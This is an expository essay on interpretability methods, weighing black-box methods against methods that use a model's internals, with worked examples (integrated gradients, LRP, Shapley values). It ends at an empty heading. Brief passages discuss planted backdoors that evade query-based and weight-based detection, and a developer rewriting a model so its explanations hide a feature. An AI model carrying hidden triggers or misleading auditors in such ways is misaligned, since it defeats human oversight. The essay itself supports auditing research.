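# Architecture-aware and architecture-agnostic interpretability: what is gained by manipulating a model's internals

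## What a method may see and change in a model

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. The models that most need explaining are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training rather than from readable rules. Some of the demand for explanations is legal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that people in the European Union harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation of it.

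Researchers can interpret a model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, or by reading, differentiating or altering its internal values. Advocates of using the internals argue that this yields explanations that inputs and outputs alone cannot give. But a tool that does so may fit only one model design, developers often withhold the access it needs, and an altered model may enter states it would never reach on its own.

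### Function, architecture, weights and activations

A model's function is the mapping from each possible input to its output. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of layers, their parts and the connections between them that computes this function. The weights are the numbers that training sets within that architecture. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

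The function a model computes does not determine its weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one can rotate a language model's main internal vectors, along with every weight matrix that interacts with them. This changes the weights and activations but not the model's behaviour.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Given "The violin sounded flat, so Marta tuned the", a good model should rank "violin" among the most likely continuations.

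The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table. This vector is the first value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position in the text. Every later component takes this total as input and adds its result to it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model called Gaperon, which has 32 layers and a running total of 4,096 numbers at each position. If each word and the comma make one token, the violin sentence has nine positions, and the residual stream alone accounts for more than a million activations across the layers.

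Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions. At the final "the", a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every position up to that point. It turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes a third set of vectors (the values) in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the running total at "the". A head that gave most of its weight to "violin" would bring information about the instrument to "the", where the model makes its prediction. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate computations determine where a head takes information from and what it carries over. Heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, so only the last position can gather information from the whole sentence.

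The second part is the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the running total by one weight matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ in one line:

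$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h$ is the running total, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $f$ is what the MLP layer adds.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the running total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because each component adds its output to the running total, the logit for "violin" is a sum of one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms to score the components. The score covers only what a component adds directly to the logit, and a head may matter more for what it supplies to later layers.

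### Four kinds of access

An investigator can do four things with a model. Querying means sending inputs and observing outputs. Reading means looking at the weights or at the activations of a run. Taking gradients means computing how fast an output would change if a number in the input or inside the model changed slightly. A single backward pass gives this rate for all the input numbers at once. Writing means setting activations or weights to chosen values and letting the model run with them.

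AI auditors use coarser labels. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as queries only, grey-box access as queries plus a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access as unrestricted. They use "outside-the-box" for material such as training data, source code and documentation. They call access "de facto white-box" when an outsider can run any computation on the model through the developer's interface but cannot copy the weights.

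Researchers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box if evaluators bring only their own data, and as white-box if they also choose the objective. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under outside-the-box. So it is safer to ask which of the four operations a method uses. Below, black-box access means only querying, and white-box access means permission to read and change weights and activations and to compute gradients. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide what access outside testers of the most advanced systems get, and it is often only black-box.

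### Four methods in brief

Occlusion is one of the simplest explanation methods. It removes or covers one part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If deleting the first "violin" from the sentence above cuts the probability of "violin" as the next token from 0.60 to 0.02, the deleted word gets an attribution of 0.58. Ferrando and colleagues note that a text with a part missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's prediction for it may be odd too.

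LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of one input, queries the model on all of them and fits a simple model to the answers. Copies close to the original count for more. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, define the explanation of an input $x$ as the simple model $g$ that makes the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

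$$D_x(g) + C(g)$$

The candidates for $g$ come from a family chosen in advance, such as weighted sums of words. The penalty $D_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the original model on inputs close to $x$, and $C$ grows with the complexity of $g$. LIME was tested on a neural network that judges sentiment, using the sentence "This is not bad." It gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together make the sentence positive, which a weighted sum of single words cannot represent.

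Gradient attribution computes derivatives instead of making the many queries. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes how this works for images. The investigator runs the picture through the network, computes the derivative of the chosen class's score with respect to every pixel, and displays the result as a map. The chapter also explains how this can go wrong. Suppose an output equals the sum of two inputs up to a ceiling of 1, and both inputs are 1. A small change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero and the method attributes nothing to either input. Occlusion would also fail if the investigator removed one input at a time, because the other would keep the output at 1.

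Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small auxiliary networks that try to separate the many signals sharing a model's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for every number in the residual stream, so many signals share the same few thousand numbers. In its usual form, an SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of features, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_d z + c$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero. People then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to give it a label, such as "musical instruments". The label is a guess about what the feature does in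 the model, and testing it requires changing the feature and observing the output.

### How far inside, and on how many models

The access a method needs is distinct from the range of models it works on, and researchers separated the two early on. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the distinction to a 1995 survey of ways to turn neural networks into if-then rules. In that survey, Andrews and colleagues graded methods by "translucency", or how far they go into the network, and separately by "portability" across architectures and training regimes. Molnar's book uses the same two terms in its chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*.

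| Method | Least access it needs | Models it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Query | Any model whose input has removable parts |
| LIME | Query | Any model, given readable input features such as words |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients | Any differentiable model, including most neural networks |
| Sparse autoencoder | Read activations (write, to test a feature) | Any network with activation vectors, after fresh training for each one |
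| Steering (adding a concept's direction to the activations) | Read and write activations | Any network with activation vectors, with a new direction for each one |
| Attention-based attribution | Read attention weights | Models with attention heads |
| Explainers for decision trees | Read the tree's splits and leaf values | Decision trees and collections of them |

Both works then partly blur the distinction between access to a model's internals and portability. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe portable methods as those that use no internal information, and *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* links low translucency to high portability. This is fair as a tendency, and the top and bottom rows of the table fit it, but the middle rows do not. Gradient attribution needs access to the model's internals, yet the same idea works on both image networks and language models. A method can also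 need no internal access and still not be portable. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's written reasoning as black-box access, but that technique is useless on a model that does not produce text.

Architecture-aware and architecture-agnostic methods sometimes produce the same numbers. *Methods Overview*, also from Molnar's book, gives the example of linear regression, where multiplying each input by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect produces Shapley values, which are usually considered a black-box form of attribution.

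### What "model-agnostic" means

Most of the literature uses "model-agnostic" for both properties. Ribeiro and colleagues define a model-agnostic approach as one that treats the original model as a black box. *Methods Overview* does the same, and classes all methods that analyse the inside of a neural network as "model-specific". In auditing, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box audits model-agnostic because they do not look "under the hood". Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, uses the word in the same sense in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*, in which the system inside could as well be a set of water-filled pipes.

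A commenter on that post asked people to stop using the phrase this way. The commenter argued that a method doesn't have to be black-box to work on new architectures, and that methods that use a model's internals and still generalise may be just what AI alignment needs. Another reader doubted that this was possible, because anyone who looks inside a model does so believing that something specific is there, and from then on the method depends on the choice of model.

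The second reader is right that every internal method assumes something, but the assumption can be weak. A method may assume only that a model is differentiable, or that it passes vectors from layer to layer, which is true of a great many architectures but not of water pipes. Methods can therefore be more or less general, and a word that covers only the extreme case leaves out the methods in between. The forum note *Why I’m not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods* already follows the commenter's usage, since it discusses which internal methods depend on the architecture.

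From here on, an *architecture-agnostic* method makes no assumptions about the model's internals and needs only queries. An *architecture-aware* method uses the model's structure, weights or activations. A *portable internal method* is an architecture-aware method that works on many architectures with small changes. Gradient attribution and SAEs are examples, while tree explainers are architecture-aware but not portable.

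### Why people want architecture-agnostic methods

Ribeiro and colleagues argued for architecture-agnostic methods because they leave a team free to use whichever model predicts best and explain it in whatever form its users can follow. Users differ in how much detail they can handle, and the paper cites one who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. The explanation can be in words even if the model computes with vectors that are meaningless to a reader. The team can also switch to a better model later without teaching everyone a new kind of explanation.

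Architecture-agnostic methods also make it easier to compare different kinds of model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to random forests, support vector machines, neural networks, linear models and nearest-neighbour models, and got the same type of explanation from each. Non-experts recruited online could use these explanations to pick which of two models would generalise better. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives auditors a further reason to use queries, which is that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice because they are direct observations of its behaviour.

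This counts less against using a model's internals than it may seem to. Ribeiro and colleagues were arguing against having to settle for models built to be readable from the start, such as a short list of rules. Someone who works with gradients can also replace one neural network with another and keep the same style of explanation. An architecture-agnostic method adds the ability to compare models that have nothing in common inside, such as a random forest and a transformer, and to study a model whose owner keeps it closed.

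Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks to the model-agnostic approach. A flexible model may use the same feature in different ways on different inputs, so explanations of single predictions can contradict one another and are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. They also accepted that people in some domains may need an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may then be unacceptable.

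## Whether behaviour alone can show how a model computes

The case for working inside a model comes down to four premises:

1. Models can behave alike and compute differently.
2. Some questions worth asking concern how a model computes.
3. Interventions on a model's internals can answer those questions.
4. They do so better, or more cheaply, than black-box work of equal effort.

An intervention sets an input or an internal quantity to a chosen value and observes the effect on the output. Whether interventions work, and what resources they require, are mostly questions for experiment. But the experiments are much less interesting if either of the first two premises is false. If models that behave alike always computed alike, an investigator with enough time could learn everything from queries, and internal access would only make the work faster. If the differences never mattered, there would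 be little reason to look for them.

### Machines that no outside experiment can tell apart

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sequential machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs, without opening it. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it takes in a symbol, moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the symbol, and gives an output. Moore showed that such experiments can identify a machine only up to functional equivalence. Two machines are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, so no outside experiment can tell them apart.

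Suppose two machines read 0s and 1s and report after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The first has two states, one for "even" and one for "odd". The second counts the 1s in cycles of four, so it has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it reports "odd" in states 1 and 3. Their outputs will always match, but after two 1s only the first machine is back in its starting state. An engineer could rewire the second machine's output to announce every fourth 1, but this wouldn't work on the first machine because its states don't hold the necessary information.

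Equivalence is one obstacle to identifying a machine from its behaviour, and not knowing the machine's size is another. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states that if a machine has $r$ states that all behave differently, an experiment of $r - 1$ steps can tell any two of them apart, and no smaller number is always enough. It also states that no algorithm can identify every machine if the number of states is unknown. However long the test runs, a larger machine could behave the same way up to that point and differently afterwards. According to the article, experimenters can still identify a large share of such machines.

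An experimenter may know the whole function a machine computes and still not know its mechanism, because equivalent machines can compute the same function in different ways. If the machine's size is unknown, the experimenter can't even be sure of the function. People who test a language model can never be sure of its function either, since they can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Two programs for adding numbers between 0 and 999 give a starker contrast than the two counting machines. One stores the answers for all million pairs and looks them up, while the other adds column by column and carries. They agree on every permitted input, but only the second contains anything like carrying. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) points out that if equal behaviour made two computations identical, a complete lookup table would be the same computation as any system it matched,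 which most theorists reject. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a system with two internal variables, only one of which ever appears in the output. A table of that system's correct output for every input history would pass a test of behaviour but fail a test of mechanism.

No real language model is a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all nine-token texts would need about $2 \times 10^{42}$ entries, more than any computer could store. Behaviour together with a limit on size therefore rules out some mechanisms, but it leaves many others possible.

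### Trained networks that behave alike

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two small networks whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities two steps after an experimenter sets the input. One network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another. In the other, the signal travels along a single path. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gains no evidence about which network they have, however many trials they run. If they also record one interior unit, with a sensor that errs a tenth of the time, they reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

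He and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Suppose an investigator wants to establish some claim about a mechanism, and accepts a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it wrongly. Let $D^*$ be the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. A test that is sure to establish the claim in the end then needs, on average, at least

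$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For the two networks above, trials that use only the input and output have $D^* = 0$, so no number of them is enough. Opening the network helps only if it makes $D^*$ positive, and the same work shows that internal recordings which miss a unit can also leave several mechanisms open.

Specially built pairs prove that two models can behave alike but compute differently. Ordinary training can also produce this difference, as He and colleagues found. They trained 30 recurrent networks on the odd-or-even task described above. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but they differed in how many hidden units carried the answer. The team also examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, with 99% accuracy. In another, it took five heads, with 97%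 accuracy.

These trained networks are not known to be functionally equivalent. An accuracy score covers only the test questions, and two networks with the same score may disagree elsewhere. So this evidence shows that the behavioural record people usually have does not determine the mechanism, which is a weaker claim than Moore's but a more practical one.

For one simple kind of network, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is. Their network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by a second, so its output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$ of the right size,

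$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

so replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes every hidden activation and leaves the output alone. The freedom is so wide that Braun and colleagues could choose weights for which the hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

The elephant example raises a difficulty for the first premise, that models that behave alike can compute differently. If every change of weights counts as a different way of computing, the premise is obviously true but of little interest. The rotation of a transformer's internal vectors that Elhage and colleagues describe changes all the numbers, but most people would call it the same method in different coordinates. A useful notion of mechanism has to ignore such changes and still distinguish a lookup table from a program that adds. *Tracking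 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes counting two models as alike if the same mechanistic interpretation fits both, which an algorithm can estimate without first interpreting either model. Some cases will be hard to classify, but any reasonable notion of mechanism would distinguish the two counting machines from each other, and likewise the two ways of adding, which is enough to support the first premise.

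### The case for ignoring how a model is built

Some researchers have argued that a good explanation should not depend on the mechanism at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a requirement that they call implementation invariance: functionally equivalent networks must receive identical attributions. The three had already stated the idea in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They illustrate it with two tiny networks:

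$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The only difference between the networks is that $f$ subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and $g$ subtracts it before. They give the same output for every input. If $x_1$ is at least 1, both output $x_1 - 1$. If $x_1$ is below 1, the quantity inside the outer ReLU is negative in $f$ and at most zero in $g$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so both networks output zero.

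At the input (3, 1) both networks output 1, and at (0, 0) both output 0. How much of the 1 is due to each input? The method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image or, here, (0, 0). It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input has moved:

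$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This avoids the problem plain gradients have when an output has reached a ceiling, because the path also passes through the region where the output was still rising. In the example, the point on the path at $\alpha$ is $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, and the output is zero until $\alpha = 1/2$ and then equals $2\alpha - 1$. In the second half of the path the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so the averages over the whole path are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. The calculation uses only the outputs along the path, so it gives the same attributions for $f$ and $g$.

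DeepLIFT, an earlier method, also compares the input with a baseline, but at every neuron. For each ReLU, it divides the change in output by the change in input, and it multiplies these ratios backwards through the network to the inputs. In $f$, the two inner ReLUs have ratios of 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2. The attributions are $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$ and $-1 \times 1/2 = -0.5$.

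In $g$, the input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1. The attributions are therefore $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. These also add up to 1, but DeepLIFT has given two different sets of attributions for the same function.

Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect. They define attribution as dividing credit for an output among the inputs, and that definition does not mention how the network computes the output. They also give a practical reason, which is that a network often has more weights than its function needs, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function. If a bank customer's income received an attribution of 1.5 under one random seed and 2 under another, while the decisions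 were identical for everyone, the customer would have good reason to distrust both numbers.

Gradients pass the test because the chain rule makes the derivative of the output with respect to an input the same whichever intermediate steps compute it. Ratios of finite changes do not follow the chain rule in general. Integrated gradients also passes, because it is built from gradients. It therefore uses the model's internals to compute a result that depends only on the model's input-output behaviour. Someone with black-box access could approximate the same numbers by nudging each input at many points on the path, but this would take more computation than using gradients.

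However, implementation invariance doesn't determine a single correct attribution, even when the complete function is known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

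### Moving credit to pixels that have no influence

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shows how badly a method can go wrong if it depends on structure. LRP starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic rule, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j,$$

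where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$. LRP is a family of such rules, and researchers have had to devise further ones for attention heads. One common variant, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested attribution methods on grids of four pictures. In one set-up, each picture has its own classifier, which has no connection to the other three pictures. Those three cannot affect that classifier's score, so any credit an attribution method gives them is an error.

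Rao and colleagues then inserted an extra layer before the classifier without changing the network's output for any input. Most of the layer's neurons pass on the original signal. Two more add up the activations from the three unconnected pictures, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so their contributions to the score cancel. But the $z^+$ rule leaves out the negative neuron and sends relevance back through the positive one. If the real picture contributes 1 and the unconnected pictures contribute 50 and −50, the rule assigns 50/51 of the relevance, or 98%, to pictures that have no influence on the score. When they applied the rewrite to a real image classifier, nearly all the attribution moved to the unconnected pictures.

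Nobody would build such a layer by accident, and the same LRP rule outperformed every other method in another of the paper's tests, of how well each method picks out the right picture in a grid. The construction matters more when someone has a motive to use it. A developer could rewrite a model so that its explanation points away from an embarrassing feature, and no test of the model's outputs would reveal the change.

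### What the axiom leaves out

Implementation invariance is a reasonable demand on methods that assign credit to inputs, but it would be a strange one to make of every explanation. If explanations could never differ between equivalent networks, none could mention that $f$ subtracts 1 after its first ReLU and $g$ before, or that one counting machine has four states and the other two, though these are facts about the machines. Sundararajan and colleagues don't suggest otherwise, and they say in their conclusion that they have not addressed the interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

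An intervention reveals the difference between the networks. At the input (3, 1), the first hidden unit has the value 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$. If an experimenter fixes it at 2 in both, the output of $f$ drops from 1 to 0 while the output of $g$ stays at 1. An accurate description of what that unit does must therefore differ between the two networks. Similarly, the two extra neurons in the rewritten image classifier cancel as long as both are present, but an engineer who didn't know this and removed the negative one to save memory would cause the unconnected pictures to affect the score.

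This reply does not justify using DeepLIFT or LRP to credit inputs. A map that highlights pixels with no influence on the output is wrong about which pixels mattered, even if signals from those pixels travel through the network before they cancel. The map is also not a good description of the mechanism, because it doesn't show that two neurons are cancelling. Researchers who want to know about the structure need methods that examine it directly.

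### The objection that only behaviour matters

A functionalist, in the sense relevant here, holds that what matters about a model is what it does. Suppose two models give the same output for every input. They will approve the same loans, give the same medical advice and leak the same secrets, so they would help or harm the same people in the same ways. No regulator, customer or victim could have a reason to prefer one, so any difference between them can't be a difference in safety or fairness. People also judge one another by behaviour rather than brain activity, as employers do when they rely on references and past work.

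The functionalist can go further and argue that questions that seem to be about mechanism are often about behaviour. Asking whether a model "really understands" addition means asking whether it will get new sums right, and asking whether it hides a dangerous habit means asking whether some input will trigger that habit. More and better queries test this directly, while an explanation of the internals is indirect evidence that researchers must still check against behaviour. The function is also well defined, whereas the elephant-shaped activations show how arbitrary the internals can be.

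(Philosophers of mind use "functionalism" for a different view, on which a mental state depends partly on its causal relations to other internal states. A functionalist of that kind can readily agree that a lookup table differs from the system it copies.)

Much of the objection is right. If two models give the same output for every input, and nobody will ever alter them, no practical decision about their outputs can depend on which one is in use. But the objection assumes that we know each model's output for every input, which we don't, and that people leave models as they are. How much these assumptions matter depends on the question being asked.

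| Question | Would the complete function answer it? | Can queries answer it in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model approve one group's loans less often than another's? | Yes | Yes, with a large enough sample |
| What change would have reversed this decision? | Yes | Often |
| What will the model do on inputs unlike those tried? | Yes | Only for the inputs that someone then tries |
| Does a secret phrase change its behaviour? | Yes | Only if the phrase is easy to guess |
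| What happens if an engineer removes or alters a part? | No | No |
| Does it keep track of something that never affects its output? | No | No |

The functionalist is right about the first two rows. If someone is refused a loan and asks what they would have to change, they need to know how the model responds to altered applications, and looking at its neurons would add little.

### Untried inputs and repair

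How a model computes is evidence of what it will output on untried inputs. Suppose a program for adding three-digit numbers gets 457 + 268 wrong. If the program is a lookup table, only that entry may be wrong. If it adds column by column and has the wrong value for 7 + 8, it fails on at least the 10,000 sums whose last digits are 7 and 8 in that order. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which method the program uses. Someone who can read the program can tell how far the fault extends, and also whether the program will work on four-digit numbers, which the column method can handle but the table doesn't cover.

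A good black-box tester could still guess that 7 + 8 was causing the error and try a dozen more sums that end in those digits, which would probably show whether the guess was right. Here, studying the internals provides the hypothesis sooner, and queries can test it. The fourth premise concerns whether having the hypothesis sooner is worth the effort of studying the internals, which depends on how easily the tester could have thought of it without help.

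Repair is different, because the function a network computes does not determine what a change to its weights will do. Two networks can both compute $y = 2x$, one by multiplying by 2 and then by 1, the other by multiplying by 0.02 and then by 100. Adding 0.1 to every weight makes the first network multiply its input by 2.1 × 1.1, or about 2.3, and the second by 0.12 × 100.1, or about 12. Braun and colleagues proved a more general result for their two-layer networks. Good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs barely constrain the hidden activations, but resistance to noise in the weights forces the network to use activations that reflect the structure of the task. Rounding a model's weights, which developers often do to make it smaller, disturbs them too, so the difference can matter even to people with no interest in explanations.

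A functionalist can also reply that developers don't need to understand a model to repair it. They usually fine-tune it on examples of the right behaviour and test the result, and this often works. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it isn't a black-box method, and the tests don't show whether it removed the cause of the fault or only hid it on the tested inputs.

Some questions are about the mechanism itself, and He and colleagues give machine consciousness as an example. Several scientific theories tie experience to a particular internal organisation. On these theories, behaviour is poor evidence of experience, because a model trained on human writing will produce the outward signs whether or not it has any. People who reject the theories won't be persuaded, but they would need to argue against them, because the objection that only behaviour matters assumes the theories are false.

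### Hidden conditions

The row about secret phrases concerns safety researchers most. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a particular string of 20 letters. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, so trying them all at a million queries a second would take some 600 trillion years. The hidden behaviour is part of the function, so the functionalist is right that this is a question about behaviour, but that doesn't help the tester. If the model were a simple program that compared its input with a stored phrase, anyone who could read the program would find the phrase at once.

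Neural networks are harder to read, and someone who plants a behaviour in one can deliberately hide it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible number of queries will uncover, and that in certain kinds of model this behaviour can stay hidden even from an investigator who has all the weights.

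The first result is a very strong reason to examine a model's internals, though the second means that doing so is not guaranteed to work. Both results concern a skilled adversary who deliberately hides something, and neither shows that the habits a model learns in ordinary training are equally well hidden.

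## What knowing the structure saves in computation

If a model has a finite number of possible inputs, an investigator with unlimited queries could try every one and write down the whole function. For questions about the function, knowing the structure can then only reduce the computation needed. Sometimes it saves little. For example, a lender can estimate a model's approval rate to within a percentage point by running it on 10,000 applications, whatever its internal structure. For other questions, researchers have proved or measured very large savings, though some of them depend on special kinds of model.

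### One backward pass against one query per number

Suppose an investigator wants to know how an output responds to a small change in each input number. With queries alone, they run the model once on the original input and once more for each number, with only that number changed slightly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this takes 150,529 queries. In general, no other choice of queries would require fewer. Even a model known to be linear has one unknown coefficient per number plus a constant, and each query gives only one equation.

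Someone with the weights can run the model forward once and then make one backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Multiplying the sensitivities at one layer by the weights that lead into it gives the sensitivities at the layer before, so the computation for all 150,528 numbers shares intermediate results. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, so the saving is around 50,000-fold. The method works for any differentiable architecture.

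But gradients only describe the effects of small changes. To find the exact effect of deleting each word in a text, an investigator usually still has to run the model once per word, even with the weights.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. In interpretability, the input's features are the team members and the model's output is the winnings. To explain an output, one starts from a reference input, switches the features one at a time to their actual values, and credits each feature with the change it causes in the output. This credit depends on the order of switching, so the Shapley value averages each feature's credit over all orders.

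A decision tree scores loan applicants. Applicants with a high income get 90 if their debt is low and 30 if it is high. Applicants with a low income get 20 if they have a steady job and 0 if they don't. Ana has a high income, a steady job and low debt, so she scores 90. The reference applicant has none of these and scores 0.

| Order of switching | Credit to income | Credit to job | Credit to debt |
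|---|---|---|---|
| Income, job, debt | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Income, debt, job | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Job, income, debt | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Job, debt, income | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Debt, income, job | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, job, income | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **10** | **30** |

Ana would still score 90 without her job, but the job gets 10 points of credit because it affects her score in the orders where it comes before her income.

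A feature's credit depends only on which features came before it, so one can group the orders by that set. For $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values. With several reference inputs, $v(S)$ is the average over them.

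Ana's case needs eight values of $v$, one for each subset of the three features. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ subsets, and an investigator who can only query the model needs the value for every one to get an exact answer. Each value has a non-zero weight in the formula, so a single untried subset could change the result by any amount. Twenty features require about a million queries for each reference input.

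In practice, people with black-box access estimate Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the best-known method, queries the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it used every subset.

The exact answer takes little computation when the tree's structure is known, because one can go through the leaves instead of the subsets. The leaf worth 90 requires Ana's income and Ana's debt, so it adds half, or 45, to each. The leaf worth 30 requires Ana's income and the reference applicant's debt, so it adds 15 to income and subtracts 15 from debt. The leaf worth 20 requires Ana's job and the reference applicant's income, so it adds 10 to job and subtracts 10 from income. The totals are 50 for income, 10 for job and 30 for debt, as before.

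If a leaf requires $p$ features to have their actual values and $q$ to have their reference values, each of the $p$ features gains $(p-1)!\,q!/(p+q)!$ of the leaf's score, and each of the $q$ features loses $p!\,(q-1)!/(p+q)!$ of it. A tree with 30 features and 1,000 leaves needs 1,000 of these small calculations instead of more than a billion queries. TreeSHAP and its variants use shortcuts of this kind. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) notes that their running time is polynomial in the size of the tree.

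### Exact values for neural networks

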